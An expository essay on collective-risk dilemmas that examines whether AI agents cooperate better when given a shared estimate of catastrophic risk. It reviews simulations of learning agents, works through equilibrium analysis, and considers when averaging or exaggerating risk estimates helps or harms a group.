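# Shared estimates of catastrophic risk as a route to cooperation among AI agents

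## The collective-risk dilemma and what a risk estimate is

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which group members lose their savings with some probability unless their combined contributions reach a target. Researchers use it as a simplified model of climate change, pandemics and other problems in which many parties must each make a sacrifice to prevent a disaster that would harm them all. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, include the spread of disruptive technologies such as AI among these problems. AI systems can also play the game. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, had people program software agents to play for them, and Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation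 Without Adaptation*, had language models play.

Players who face the same danger may disagree about how likely it is. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk Perception* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which groups of learning agents reached the target less often when their members disagreed strongly about the risk. Whether AI agents should therefore be given a single estimate depends on what an estimate is and how it affects the game.

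### The rules, and how people play

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008, in a laboratory experiment about climate change. In the standard version, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and then everybody sees what each player put in. The target is 120 units, half of what the group owns at the start. A player who puts in 2 units every round contributes 20 in all, an equal share of the target. Nobody gets a contribution back.

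If the pool holds at least 120 units after the last round, all players keep what they did not contribute. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability *p*; otherwise they keep them. The expected payoff of a choice is the average a player would earn from it if the same gamble were repeated many times. A player who has contributed *x* units has an expected payoff of 40 − *x* if the group succeeds and (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) if it fails.

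Huynh and colleagues report that Milinski's groups reached the target half the time when *p* was 0.9 and never when it was 0.1. At 0.1, missing the target was the better deal, because six players who contribute nothing can expect 36 units each, compared with 20 if they all pay an equal share. At 0.9, players who contribute nothing can expect only 4 units each, a fifth of what they would keep by paying equal shares, yet half the groups still missed the target.

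People can do better than that. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, kept the numbers of the standard game but replaced the 90% chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 90% of what remained. In their control condition, 15 of 17 groups reached the target. But the contributions also paid for real carbon emission certificates, so some of the giving may have had little to do with the threatened loss.

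### Free-riding and coordination

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Huynh and colleagues work out all the equilibria of the standard game for every *p* below 1, in terms of each player's total contribution. One equilibrium is always that everyone contributes nothing. A single player can contribute at most 40 units, which does not reach 120, so a lone contributor would lose the money and gain nothing.

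A group that collects exactly 120 units is also in equilibrium if no player would do better by contributing nothing. A player who contributes nothing keeps all 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, so a player will contribute *x* only if 40 − *x* is at least 40(1 − *p*), which means *x* ≤ 40*p*. Six players will therefore contribute at most 240*p* in total, which reaches the target only when *p* is at least one half. At exactly one half, contributing an equal share and contributing nothing have the same expected payoff. Terrucha and colleagues chose a 50% risk for this reason, with groups of four and a target of 80. A group that misses the target in their game may have failed to coordinate, or may have chosen to accept the risk.

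Here is what one player can expect from paying 20 units or nothing, depending on what the other five put in.

| The other five put in | Pay 20, *p* = 0.9 | Pay 0, *p* = 0.9 | Pay 20, *p* = 0.1 | Pay 0, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 4 | 18 | 36 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| 120 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

When the others have covered the target by themselves, a player does best to free-ride by contributing nothing. The temptation to free-ride persists because, within any one group, whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff, whether or not the group succeeds. When the others put in only 60, a contribution of 20 is wasted. Contributing makes sense only if the player is pivotal, meaning that this one contribution decides whether the group reaches the target, and the risk is high enough.

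So the game is also a coordination problem. At *p* = 0.9, a player does at least as well on average by paying up to 36 units as by letting the group fail. All six players paying 20 is an equilibrium, but so is three paying 36, one paying 12 and two paying nothing. The players have to settle on one equilibrium without knowing what the others will do.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues put the two considerations into one condition. In their simpler version each player either gives a fixed fraction of the endowment or gives nothing, once. Contributing is worthwhile if

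risk of disaster × chance of being pivotal > fraction of the endowment it costs.

If a contribution is a tenth of what a player stands to lose, then at a risk of 0.9 the player needs about an 11% chance of being pivotal, meaning that the group reaches its target only if the player contributes, for contributing to be worthwhile. At a risk of 0.2, the player needs a 50% chance. The decision therefore depends on the player's beliefs about the other players as well as about the disaster, because the probability of disaster is multiplied by the chance of being pivotal.

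*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that shows how much the second belief matters. It used a different game, in which groups of ten players made contributions that also earned everyone a small return. Without a catastrophe to avoid, that game is a prisoners' dilemma, because each player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do. A large loss for falling short of a known threshold turns it into a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which nobody contributes and another in which everyone contributes an equal share of the threshold. The players could announce non-binding pledges first. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the two groups that failed, one person had contributed far less than they pledged.

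In ten of those 20 groups, the players knew only that a spinning wheel would set the loss between €10 and €20. All ten groups succeeded. These players were uncertain about the loss, but they all had the same range, unlike players who each have a private opinion of how bad things are.

### Estimate, exposure and attitude

Calling an agent "worried about risk" may mean any of three things, and the argument for a shared estimate applies to only one of them.

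An agent's *risk estimate*, or risk perception, is the probability it assigns to disaster if the group misses the target. Its *risk exposure* is the probability or size of the loss it would suffer, whatever it believes. Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, illustrate this distinction with the COVID-19 pandemic. Countries judged the threat differently, while age and medical conditions made some people more vulnerable than others. *Risk attitude* is how an agent weighs a gamble against a sure outcome, given its estimate. A risk-neutral agent compares only expected payoffs. A risk-averse agent will give up some expected payoff for certainty, and a risk-loving agent will give some up for the chance of a larger win.

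Suppose agents A and B belong to separate groups of six, and each is the only member of its group still to decide. In each group, the other five have contributed 100 units in total, 20 short of the target. The true probability of disaster if a group misses its target is 0.6. A risk-neutral agent that knows this, and would lose everything in a disaster, contributes the 20 units because it then keeps 20 for certain, whereas refusing would leave it with 0.4 × 40 = 16 on average.

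A and B both refuse. A believes the probability is only 0.3, so refusing looks worth 0.7 × 40 = 28. B correctly puts the probability at 0.6, but may refuse because the disaster would destroy only half its savings, which makes refusing worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28. Or B may be as exposed as everyone else and like to gamble.

The two agents' refusals look the same to an onlooker. But telling both agents the true probability changes only A's mind, because B already knew it.

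Luo and colleagues represent an agent's attitude to risk with a standard formula that values savings of *s* units at *s* raised to the power 1 − *a*, where *a* is zero for a risk-neutral agent, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-loving one. In the last seat, an agent with *a* = 0 contributes if its risk estimate is above 0.5. The threshold is about 0.29 for *a* = 0.5 and 0.75 for *a* = −1, and it falls towards zero as *a* approaches 1. Huynh and colleagues point out that strong risk aversion could justify contributing an equal share even when the risk is low. We therefore cannot infer an agent's risk estimate from its contributions without knowing its attitude to risk.

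Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty and adaptive strategy*, modelled this separation mathematically in a population where successful strategies spread by imitation. Some agents pay a small fee to learn the true risk, which changes from game to game, and contribute only if it reaches their personal tolerance threshold. Compared with a population made up only of agents that always contribute and agents that never do, a population that included these informed agents cooperated more when their threshold was low and less when it was high, even though they knew the true risk in both cases.

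In experiments with people, an effect of risk attitude on contributions has been surprisingly hard to detect in this kind of game. Luo and colleagues measured attitude by having people choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and found no significant link with contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg used a questionnaire and found none either. In Luo's control condition, however, the loss after a missed target was certain. The only uncertainty was what the other players would do, so the result is little evidence of how attitude affects contributions when the disaster itself is a matter of chance.

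### Where an AI agent's estimate comes from

Some agents never hold an explicit probability. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. The agents in both of Merhej's studies are independent learners, which means that each learns only from its own actions and rewards and does not model the others. Each keeps one score for contributing and one for refusing. After every game it shrinks both scores slightly and adds the payoff to the score of the action it took. The higher an action's score, the more often the agent chooses it. The agent stores no value for *p*, but how often disaster struck during training shapes its scores, so it ends up acting as if it had an estimate. Merhej and colleagues produce a "low risk perception" by making disaster strike less often during training than it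 really would.

Experience can lead such agents to different risk estimates even when nobody intends it, and their estimates depend more on luck when catastrophes are rarer. Suppose the true risk is 10% and an agent has missed 20 targets. The chance that it has never experienced a disaster is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Another agent that has missed the same number of targets may have experienced four or five disasters.

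A language model's risk estimate has other sources. Its training text contains people's views about how dangerous things are, and models trained on different text learn different views. The prompt, the written instructions for a task, may state a probability, or may only call the outcome a "disaster" and leave the model to estimate how likely it is. Developers also train their models further in different ways, and the people who deploy agents add their own instructions.

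These are only reasons to expect different estimates, and the closest evidence to a measurement is about behaviour. Huynh and colleagues gave five models from five developers the same rules and the same stated risks, and the models did not all play alike. In the experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, group members' savings differed more when people programmed agents to play for them than when they played themselves. But every participant in that experiment had been told the same figure, 50%, so the difference probably came from something other than their estimates.

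### The proposal

The simplest version of the proposal is that agents will cooperate more if they are all given the same estimate of the risk. This is based on the simulations, where agents at low risk cut their contributions by more than agents at high risk raised theirs, so a divided group collected less than a uniform one with the same average risk. Merhej and colleagues conclude that risk perceptions need to be aligned, and they suggest education as a way to do this for people. For AI agents, one could publish a single figure that all of them know the others have seen, start them all from the same initial probabilities, or let them tell each other what they think the risk is.

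The advice covers agent A but not agent B. Where exposure really differs and nobody can change it, Merhej and colleagues suggest using agents that care to some degree about the rest of the group, or contracts under which those with more to lose pay the others to contribute. An estimate is shared when all the agents hold the same probability, or nearly the same, even if it is wrong. A group whose members all believed A's figure of 0.3 would therefore have a shared estimate.

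## What disagreement about risk does to a group of learning agents

The case for a shared estimate rests largely on one simulated population, which Merhej and colleagues described in a workshop paper posted in January 2022 and, at greater length, in a journal article later that year. In both papers, strong disagreement about risk was harmful, while mild disagreement made almost no difference. Much of this pattern comes from the way these agents learn, so the learning rule needs about as much attention as the results.

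### The simulated population

For each one-round game, the program picks six of the 200 agents at random. Every agent starts each game with the same wealth and contributes either 10% of it or nothing. If at least three contribute, the group is safe. If fewer do, then with probability *r* (the *p* of the standard game) a disaster takes 70% of what each agent has left.

To create disagreement, Merhej and colleagues split the population in half. During training, a missed target leads to disaster with probability *r* + δ for agents in one half and *r* − δ for agents in the other, so the average stays at *r*. The program draws the disaster separately for each agent, so when a group misses its target, one member can suffer a disaster while another does not. In the journal article's evaluation after training, every agent faces the true risk *r*.

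With *r* = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, for example, half the agents (the high-estimate agents) learn in a world where 70% of missed targets end in disaster, and the other half (the low-estimate agents) learn in a world where 30% do. All the agents then play in a world where 50% do.

The journal article covers two sets of runs. In one, δ stays at 0.1 while *r* goes from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other, *r* stays at 0.5 while δ grows from 0 to 0.5. Each agent plays at least 30,000 training games, and the results are averages over five runs.

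### How the agents learn

The agents use a version of a rule that Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, proposed to describe how people's play changes with experience in laboratory games. After every game an agent updates its two scores, for contributing and for refusing, like this:

new score of the action it took = (1 − φ) × old score + payoff

new score of the other action = (1 − φ) × old score

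The forgetting rate φ is 0.001, so each score loses a thousandth of its value with every game. The payoff is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's wealth after the game to its wealth before. Using logarithms makes a 10% loss count the same for a rich agent as for a poor one. An agent that refuses to contribute gets 0 if it escapes disaster and log 0.3, or −1.204, if it doesn't. An agent that contributes gets log 0.9, or −0.105, if it escapes and log 0.27, or −1.309, if it doesn't.

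No payoff is above zero, so each score is a slowly fading tally of losses. The agent turns the two scores into a probability with the softmax function:

chance of contributing = e^(score for contributing) ÷ (e^(score for contributing) + e^(score for refusing))

An agent whose scores are both −10 has an even chance of contributing. Suppose it refuses, its group misses the target, and disaster strikes. Both scores first move a thousandth of the way toward zero, to −9.99. The agent then adds −1.204 to the score for refusing, bringing it to −11.194, and its chance of contributing in the next game rises to 77%. The other three possible outcomes would have affected the same agent as follows.

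| What happened | Score for contributing | Score for refusing | Chance of contributing next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, disaster | −9.990 | −11.194 | 77% |
| Refused, no disaster | −9.990 | −9.990 | 50% |
| Contributed, no disaster | −10.095 | −9.990 | 47% |
| Contributed, disaster | −11.299 | −9.990 | 21% |

The third row is odd because even a contribution that saves the whole group makes the agent a little less likely to contribute again. This happens because the agent gave something up to contribute and never sees what would have happened if it hadn't.

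This differs from Roth and Erev's basic rule, in which the probability of an action is its share of the total score. As the scores build up under that rule, each new payoff changes the shares less, so learning slows with practice, as it does in people. The basic rule doesn't work with negative scores, which is why Merhej and colleagues switched to softmax. Under softmax, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a disaster after a refusal multiplies the odds of contributing by about 3.3 whether it is the agent's tenth game or its thirty-thousandth. Merhej and colleagues chose the rule partly because it captures the slowing of human learning, but their variant seems to have lost that property. The original rule's record in describing people is therefore weaker support for these simulations than it would be if they had used that rule unchanged.

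### Where disagreement does harm

With δ = 0.1, the journal article shows no significant difference between divided and undivided populations at any *r* of 0.3 or more. Both kinds of population reached the target about equally often, contributed similar amounts and kept a similar amount of their wealth. In divided populations, high-estimate agents contributed somewhat more than low-estimate agents, and the higher and lower contributions roughly offset each other.

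With the same δ at *r* = 0.1, high-estimate agents contributed about 45% of the time and low-estimate agents only 3%. Total contributions fell, and groups reached the target less often. The population as a whole did not end up poorer, because the savings from contributing less offset the losses from extra disasters. At a true risk of 0.1, six agents who all refuse to contribute keep 93% of their wealth on average, while six who all contribute keep 90%. The high-estimate agents did end up worse off than the low-estimate ones, because they contributed more to groups that usually missed the target.

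In the runs at *r* = 0.5, success, contributions and remaining wealth all declined as δ grew, with the steepest drop at the largest value, δ = 0.5. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives*, a third paper by the same team (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022), gives the clearest figures. It uses the same game and learning rule but treats the two risk levels as real differences in exposure. Groups succeeded about 80% of the time when all agents faced the same risk, but only 27% of the time at δ = 0.5, where high-risk agents contributed in 58% of games and low-risk agents almost never did.

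A simple calculation helps to explain why disagreement was harmless in some runs and ruinous in others. If all six agents contribute, each gets log 0.9. If all six refuse, each can expect *r* × log 0.3. The first is better only if

*r* > log 0.9 ÷ log 0.3 ≈ 0.0875.

Below that level an agent is better off if nobody contributes than if everybody does. (For risk-neutral agents the level would be 0.1 ÷ 0.7, about 0.143. Logarithmic payoffs make agents risk-averse, so they are willing to insure against smaller dangers.)

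When *r* was 0.3 or more and δ was 0.1, the low-estimate half trained at a risk of 0.2 or higher, well above the level at which the danger becomes worth preventing, so the two halves differed only about how great the danger was. At *r* = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the low-estimate half trained at zero risk. At *r* = 0.5, its training risk was still just above the level, at 0.1, when δ was 0.4, and fell to zero when δ reached 0.5. Both dramatic results therefore come from populations in which half the agents had learned that the danger was not worth preventing.

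With the values of *r* and δ in the journal article, the lower risk is always either zero or at least 0.1. No simulated population had a low-estimate half that trained at a risk such as 0.05, so the simulations don't show whether cooperation collapses once an estimate falls below 0.0875 or only when it is close to zero. In the worst runs, half the population had never experienced a disaster. We would normally call that denial of the danger, and most disagreements about risk are milder.

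### Why the worried do not make up for the unworried

Half the group overestimates the risk by the same amount that the other half underestimates it, yet their contributions do not balance. This asymmetry can be derived from the learning rule in a few steps, though Merhej and colleagues do not do so.

Suppose an agent's score for refusing has dropped far below its score for contributing. The agent will contribute nearly every time, and each contribution will push that score down until it has caught up. Over a long run the two scores therefore stay close together, which means that the agent has charged roughly the same total loss to each action. If contributing costs it twice as much per game as refusing, it must be contributing half as often. In other words,

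odds of contributing ≈ average loss when refusing ÷ average loss when contributing.

For the high-estimate agents at *r* = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the average loss is about 0.218 when they refuse and 0.261 when they contribute. The ratio is 0.83, which corresponds to contributing in 45% of games, as in the simulation. A low-estimate agent in that population never loses anything by refusing, so under the formula alone it would stop contributing. But as its memory of past losses fades, the two scores move closer together again until it tries contributing, which happens in about 3% of games, also matching the simulation.

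The table gives the results of this calculation for five populations. "Undivided" means that every agent trained at the true risk.

| True risk *r* and disagreement δ | Undivided agents contribute | High-estimate agents contribute | Low-estimate agents contribute | Success, undivided | Success, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | 37% | 45% | 3% | 39% | 16% |
| *r* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 | 51% | 55% | 44% | 67% | 65% |
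| *r* = 0.5, δ = 0.3 | 57% | 63% | 43% | 77% | 71% |
| *r* = 0.5, δ = 0.4 | 57% | 63% | 33% | 77% | 62% |
| *r* = 0.5, δ = 0.5 | 57% | 58% | 3% | 77% | 27% |

These are calculated values, not the team's measurements, but they are within a few points of every figure the three papers give for these cases. For example, Merhej and colleagues measured 60% contributions and 80% success in the undivided population at *r* = 0.5, compared with 57% and 77% here.

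The formula explains the asymmetry. More frequent disasters increase the expected loss from refusing, but also from contributing, because a contributor whose group falls short loses 70% of its remaining wealth like everybody else. An agent that meets many disasters learns that both actions turn out badly. When disasters become rarer, the expected loss from refusing shrinks towards zero, while a contribution still costs 10%. A high perceived risk therefore has a limited effect on whether these agents contribute, but a low one can stop them contributing almost completely.

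The low-estimate agents also make it harder for the others to learn to contribute. At *r* = 0.5, a contributor's group reaches the target about 88% of the time in an undivided population. At δ = 0.5 that falls to 48%, because half of its potential partners have stopped contributing. The high-estimate agents in that population face certain disaster whenever their group fails, which is twice the true risk, yet they contribute about as often as agents trained at a risk of 0.5.

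A smarter agent might respond quite differently, because the rule only makes the action with the smaller loss more likely. At *r* = 0.1 the high-estimate agents lose more by contributing than by refusing, yet they still contribute in almost half their games. In their workshop paper, Merhej and colleagues compared the learners with a benchmark in which all the agents of one class choose a strategy together, and each class responds to the other in its own interest. Low-risk learners ended up close to this benchmark, but high-risk learners contributed less than it prescribes. Some of the shortfall therefore reflects a failure to learn or coordinate among the high-risk agents, who had good reason to contribute.

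Changing how agents learn can even reverse the effect of a difference between them. *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2021) contrasts independent learners with the imitators of evolutionary models, who copy whoever is doing better. Earlier work had found that wealth inequality can help a population of imitators cooperate, provided that rich and poor imitate each other. Among independent learners, inequality made success less likely. Nobody has shown the same reversal for disagreement about risk, but it would be rash to assume that the results carry over to agents that learn differently.

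### Sorting like with like, and unequal wealth

So far the two halves have mixed at random. Only one group in 64 then consists entirely of low-estimate agents, so almost every agent has some high-estimate partners, and the two halves succeed at similar rates. Disagreement by itself therefore produced little inequality in the simulations, and the missed targets hurt everybody.

Merhej and colleagues then made agents more likely to play with others from their own half, up to the point where the halves never met. They ran this with δ at 0.3 and at 0.5. The agents' contributions hardly changed, but as sorting increased, high-estimate agents reached the target more often and low-estimate agents less often. The gap was wider at δ = 0.5. As a result, high-estimate agents ended up richer and low-estimate agents poorer.

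A group of six worried agents, each contributing 58% of the time, reaches the target in about 79% of games, while a group of six unworried agents, each contributing 3% of the time, practically never does. In mixed groups, the unworried agents benefit from the worried agents' contributions, but they lose that benefit when agents are sorted by type. Which agents disagreement harms therefore depends on how they are grouped, even when nobody's behaviour changes.

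The journal article also covers unequal populations, in which a fifth of the agents hold half the wealth. Each rich agent has four times as much as a poor one. A rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the target and a poor agent's about 21%, so a group of six poor agents needs five contributors, instead of the three needed when wealth is equal. About a quarter of all groups are entirely poor, and at *r* = 0.3, 95.5% of those missed the target. The unequal population collected about as much as an equal one, but its groups failed up to twice as often because the money was unevenly spread across them.

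Merhej and colleagues combined the two kinds of difference by giving the rich agents the high estimates and the poor agents the low ones. They based this pairing on a survey that found less public awareness of climate risk in poorer countries. At *r* = 0.5 and without disagreement, inequality cut success by about 20%. As δ grew, the unequal population's disadvantage shrank, and at high δ it disappeared, because disagreement had already reduced success so much that inequality could reduce it little further. They did not test the reverse pairing, which might have led to less success, since the agents with the most to contribute would have had the least reason to do so.

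In equal, undivided populations at *r* = 0.3, success fell from 85% in pairs to around 40% in groups of twenty. But all the runs with disagreement used groups of six, so we also do not know whether larger groups would cope with disagreement better or worse.

### Does this support aligning estimates?

Merhej and colleagues recommend education for people, and knowledge transfer and communication for AI agents with conflicting beliefs. They simulated none of these mechanisms. They compared populations that trained with disagreement to populations that trained without it, but no run starts with a divided population and then brings its estimates together. The only remedy they simulated, in the paper on financial incentives, is a system of payments for agents whose actual exposure differs.

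The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of accuracy. Every agent in the undivided populations trained at the true risk, so the agents were both in agreement and correct. The benefit may come entirely from correcting the agents that underestimated the danger. A population that agreed on a risk of zero would do worse than any of the divided ones, since each agent would contribute in about 3% of games and almost no group would reach the target.

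Merhej and colleagues write in the workshop paper that whether a difference in risk comes from exposure or perception is "irrelevant" to the policies that agents learn. This is correct within the model, because the agents respond only to the losses they suffer. But it also means that the low-estimate agents have no mistaken belief to correct. They have learned a sensible response to the world they trained in, and they have no way of taking in the true probability. Zhou and colleagues' model is closer to what people usually mean by informing someone of a danger, because its agents pay to find out the true risk and then act on it.

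The model implies that one way to align its agents is to let them all keep learning in the real world. A score keeps less than 1% of its old content after 5,000 games, so agents that all met disasters at the true rate would lose their differences within a small fraction of the time they spent in training. The disagreement lasts only because the program keeps giving the two halves different experiences. This is hardly a solution for a real catastrophe, because the agents would have to live through several disasters to learn how common they are. But it suggests that designers would need to align the training environment for agents of this kind, and that messages about the risk would have no effect unless the designers also gave the agents a way to use them.

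The results for mild disagreement may be the most useful to a designer, though the recommendation gives them little attention. Agents that trained at 0.2 and 0.4 did about as well together as agents that all trained at 0.3, so giving every agent exactly the same estimate would have gained them almost nothing. The large losses came when half the population had learned to see no danger at all. A designer could prevent that just by keeping every agent's estimate clearly above the level at which contributing stops being worthwhile.

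## When a common estimate helps and when it backfires

Requiring every agent's estimate of the risk to meet some minimum is less demanding than requiring all agents to hold the same estimate. The argument for a single estimate is that agents disagree about the risk and disagreement lowers cooperation, so they should be made to agree. The full argument needs four premises, and this short version omits the last two.

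1. The agents hold different estimates of the same risk.
2. They cooperate less than they would if they all held the same estimate.
3. The estimate they would end up sharing is high enough to make them contribute.
4. The disaster really is likely enough to be worth the cost of preventing it.

The first is a question of fact about a particular group. The simulations support the second for one kind of learning agent. The third and fourth depend on which estimate the agents settle on and how dangerous the world is, and "make them agree" doesn't specify either.

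The standard game, with six players, 40 units each and a target of 120, is simple enough to check the argument exactly, at least for agents that compare expected payoffs. The simulated learners did not quite do this. Merhej and colleagues tested whether the learned strategies formed a Nash equilibrium and found that any single agent would have earned more by never contributing while the others kept their strategies. The cases below therefore show how agreement affects incentives, which learners may not follow closely.

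### The game at a single risk level

When *p* is below 1, the game has at most two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody contributes anything. In the other, which is possible only if *p* is at least 1/2, the group collects exactly 120 units and no player pays more than 40*p*. Huynh and colleagues prove this by ruling out every other total. If some players have paid but the total is below 120, any of them would have a higher expected payoff by paying nothing, since the group fails either way. If the total is above 120, it is at least 122 because contributions are even numbers, so somebody could pay 2 units less and the group would still succeed.

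(At *p* = 1 a missed target leaves every player with zero, whatever they paid. Nobody then gains by stopping, and many failing groups are in equilibrium too.)

Letting players react to each other over ten rounds doesn't change the possible totals. A player who never pays can expect at least 40(1 − *p*) whatever the others do, so no equilibrium can leave anyone with less. This again limits each player's contribution to 40*p*. Huynh and colleagues don't claim that the players' plans would still be sensible after an unexpected move.

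The group keeps 120 units if it succeeds and expects 240(1 − *p*) if nobody pays, so it is better off succeeding when *p* is above 1/2. Success also becomes possible at that threshold. In other versions of the game the two thresholds differ, and much of the case for exaggerating the risk comes from those versions.

### Different estimates in the same game

Huynh and colleagues give every player the same *p*. Their paper does not cover differing estimates, but extending the result to them takes only one change to the proof. Suppose agent *i* holds the estimate *pᵢ*, below 1, and the agents know each other's estimates. The arguments about a pool that is too small or too large still hold. With exactly 120 in the pool, agent *i* is willing to contribute its share only if the share is at most 40*pᵢ*. These six limits add up to 240 times the average estimate. If the agents can contribute unequal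 shares, the average estimate must therefore be at least 1/2, but individual estimates can be lower.

Contributions come in even numbers, so the ceilings round down, and an average estimate of 0.5 can fall short. For example, three estimates of 0.48 and three of 0.52 average 0.5, but they give three ceilings of 18 and three of 20, a total of only 114. An average of 0.55 is always enough.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) described a closely related result in *Provision of Public Goods*. They considered people who chip in for a streetlight that each of them values differently. Any split of the cost is an equilibrium if it covers the cost exactly and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. In the collective-risk game, an agent's expected loss from a missed target, 40*pᵢ*, corresponds to the light's value.

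Unlike in the standard collective-risk game, the collector in their game returns the money if it doesn't cover the cost. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that nobody, even by accident, plays a strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than an alternative. In every robust equilibrium that remains, the people build the light if its total value exceeds its cost. Without refunds, a contributor can lose the money for nothing, and the equilibrium in which nobody pays survives. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows everyone's valuation, which they call a very strong assumption, and the extension to differing estimates also relies on it.

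Suppose instead that three agents have an estimate of 0.3 and three have an estimate of 0.8. Their ceilings are 12 and 32. An equal split of 20 fails because each low-estimate agent expects to keep 28 units on average if it refuses. But the group can still succeed if the low-estimate agents contribute 10 each and the high-estimate agents contribute 30 each. By its own estimate, every agent then does better than it would by refusing. The low-estimate agents keep 30 units instead of an expected 28, and the high-estimate agents keep 10 instead of an expected 8.

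If all six agents adopt the average estimate of 0.55, each agent's ceiling becomes 22 and the equal split also works. This helps, but the ceilings still add up to 132 units, as they did before. Averaging only shifts willingness to contribute from some agents to others, so (rounding aside) it can't rescue a group that was already free to use unequal shares.

A common estimate makes the equal split available, which otherwise requires every estimate to be at least 1/2. This helps because an equal split is the obvious arrangement, and most of the language models that Huynh and colleagues tested paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk. Unequal shares, such as 10 and 30, require the agents to work out who believes what. Some unequal splits are also possible in theory but unlikely in practice. Estimates of 0.05 and 0.95 also average 0.5, but the ceilings are then 2 and 38, and the group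 succeeds only if three agents contribute nearly everything they own.

Averaging also raises the low-estimate agents' share from 10 units to 20, which is more than their old estimate would justify. And if agents play while their opinions are still changing, the final average doesn't fully determine how much they cooperate. In simulations from *Cooperation in collective dilemmas under opinion-based risk perceptions* (Chica Serrano, Vargas Pérez and Hernandez, 2026), the way opinions changed over time affected cooperation even when the final averages were similar.

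### When every contribution is the same size

Suppose instead that each agent can pay 20 units or nothing, and that the group is safe if enough agents pay. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games of this type and found that it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number of people to pay, with or without refunds. They were not studying disagreement about risk. When estimates differ, a pivotal agent keeps 20 units for certain if it pays and expects 40(1 − *pᵢ*) if it doesn't, so it pays only if its estimate is at least 1/2. The group's safety then depends on how many agents have estimates of at least 1/2, not on the average estimate.

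Suppose a group needs three contributors, and three agents estimate the risk of catastrophe at 0.8 while three others estimate it at 0.1. The three worried agents contribute and keep 20 units each, because if one of them refused, the group would fall short and that agent would expect to keep only 8. The other three keep all 40, and the group succeeds despite sharp disagreement about the risk.

Averaging gives every agent an estimate of 0.45. Even an agent that could save the group by paying now prefers not to, because it expects 22 units if it doesn't pay and is certain of only 20 if it does. Paying is even worse in every other situation, so cooperation ends.

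Averaging can leave the group worse off even when it corrects the worried agents' estimates. Suppose the true risk is exactly 0.45. Before the averaging, the group kept 3 × 20 + 3 × 40 = 180 units. Afterwards it expects to keep 6 × 22 = 132, which is 48 fewer. The group loses because three contributions protect all six agents' savings, but each agent counts only its own savings when deciding whether to contribute.

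Averaging instead makes success possible if the group needs five payers and the estimates are 0.8 for three agents and 0.3 for the other three. Without averaging, only three agents are willing to pay, which is too few, so nobody pays. At the average of 0.55, five agents can pay and keep 20 units each, instead of the 18 they would expect if one of them refused. All six would still prefer to be the one who doesn't pay and keeps 40.

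The simulated agents in Merhej and colleagues' work played a game of this kind, in which at least three of a group's six members had to contribute for it to succeed. In the most divided population, about two thirds of randomly formed groups had at least three high-estimate agents. Up to two thirds of groups could have succeeded if those agents had recognised when they were needed, but only 27% did. Disagreement did prevent the remaining third from succeeding, so the second premise holds for those groups, but much of the collapse came from how the agents learned.

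### Agreement on a false number

Agents who agree on the risk of catastrophe can still do worse than they could have if their estimate is wrong. If all six agents in the standard game estimate the risk at 0.6 when it is really 0.3, they split the target equally and keep 20 units each. Had they known the true risk, they would have contributed nothing and kept 28 on average. If they estimate it at 0.3 when it is really 0.8, they contribute nothing and keep 8 on average, when splitting the target would have left them with 20 each.

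An error in the risk estimate is mostly harmless if the estimate and the true risk are on the same side of 1/2. Agents that estimate a true risk of 0.6 as 0.9 still pay 20 each. But the error raises the most each will pay from 24 to 36, so an agent may accept a share of 30 and keep 10 units, when letting the group fail would have left it 16 on average.

An error that crosses the line costs each agent the difference between 40 × the true risk and 20, in whichever direction it goes. For risk-neutral agents, then, the standard game gives no general reason to err on the high side. (People who think an irreversible disaster is worse than its expected cost will object, and fairly, but that is an attitude to risk and needs no false estimate.)

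Underestimating the risk is easier to discover than overestimating it, because disaster can strike only after a missed target. Agents that underestimate the risk miss targets and see whether disaster follows, though they bear any losses. Agents that overestimate it and always contribute enough to meet the target don't get this evidence.

### Exaggerating on purpose

Agents respond to what they believe, so a designer might want to deliberately set the shared estimate too high. *Information manipulation and climate agreements* offers a rationale for why news media and some environmental groups exaggerate climate damage. In its model, once the exaggeration has occurred, it leads more countries to join an agreement, which raises global welfare. However, its effect on participation and welfare is ambiguous when judged in advance.

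In the game with three payers, exaggerating the risk can help the group. Success costs the group 60 of its 240 units, so it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1/4, but no agent will pay if it believes the risk is below 1/2. If the true risk is 0.45 and a designer persuades everyone that it is 0.6, three agents pay and the group ends up, on average, 48 units better off than it would with an accurate estimate.

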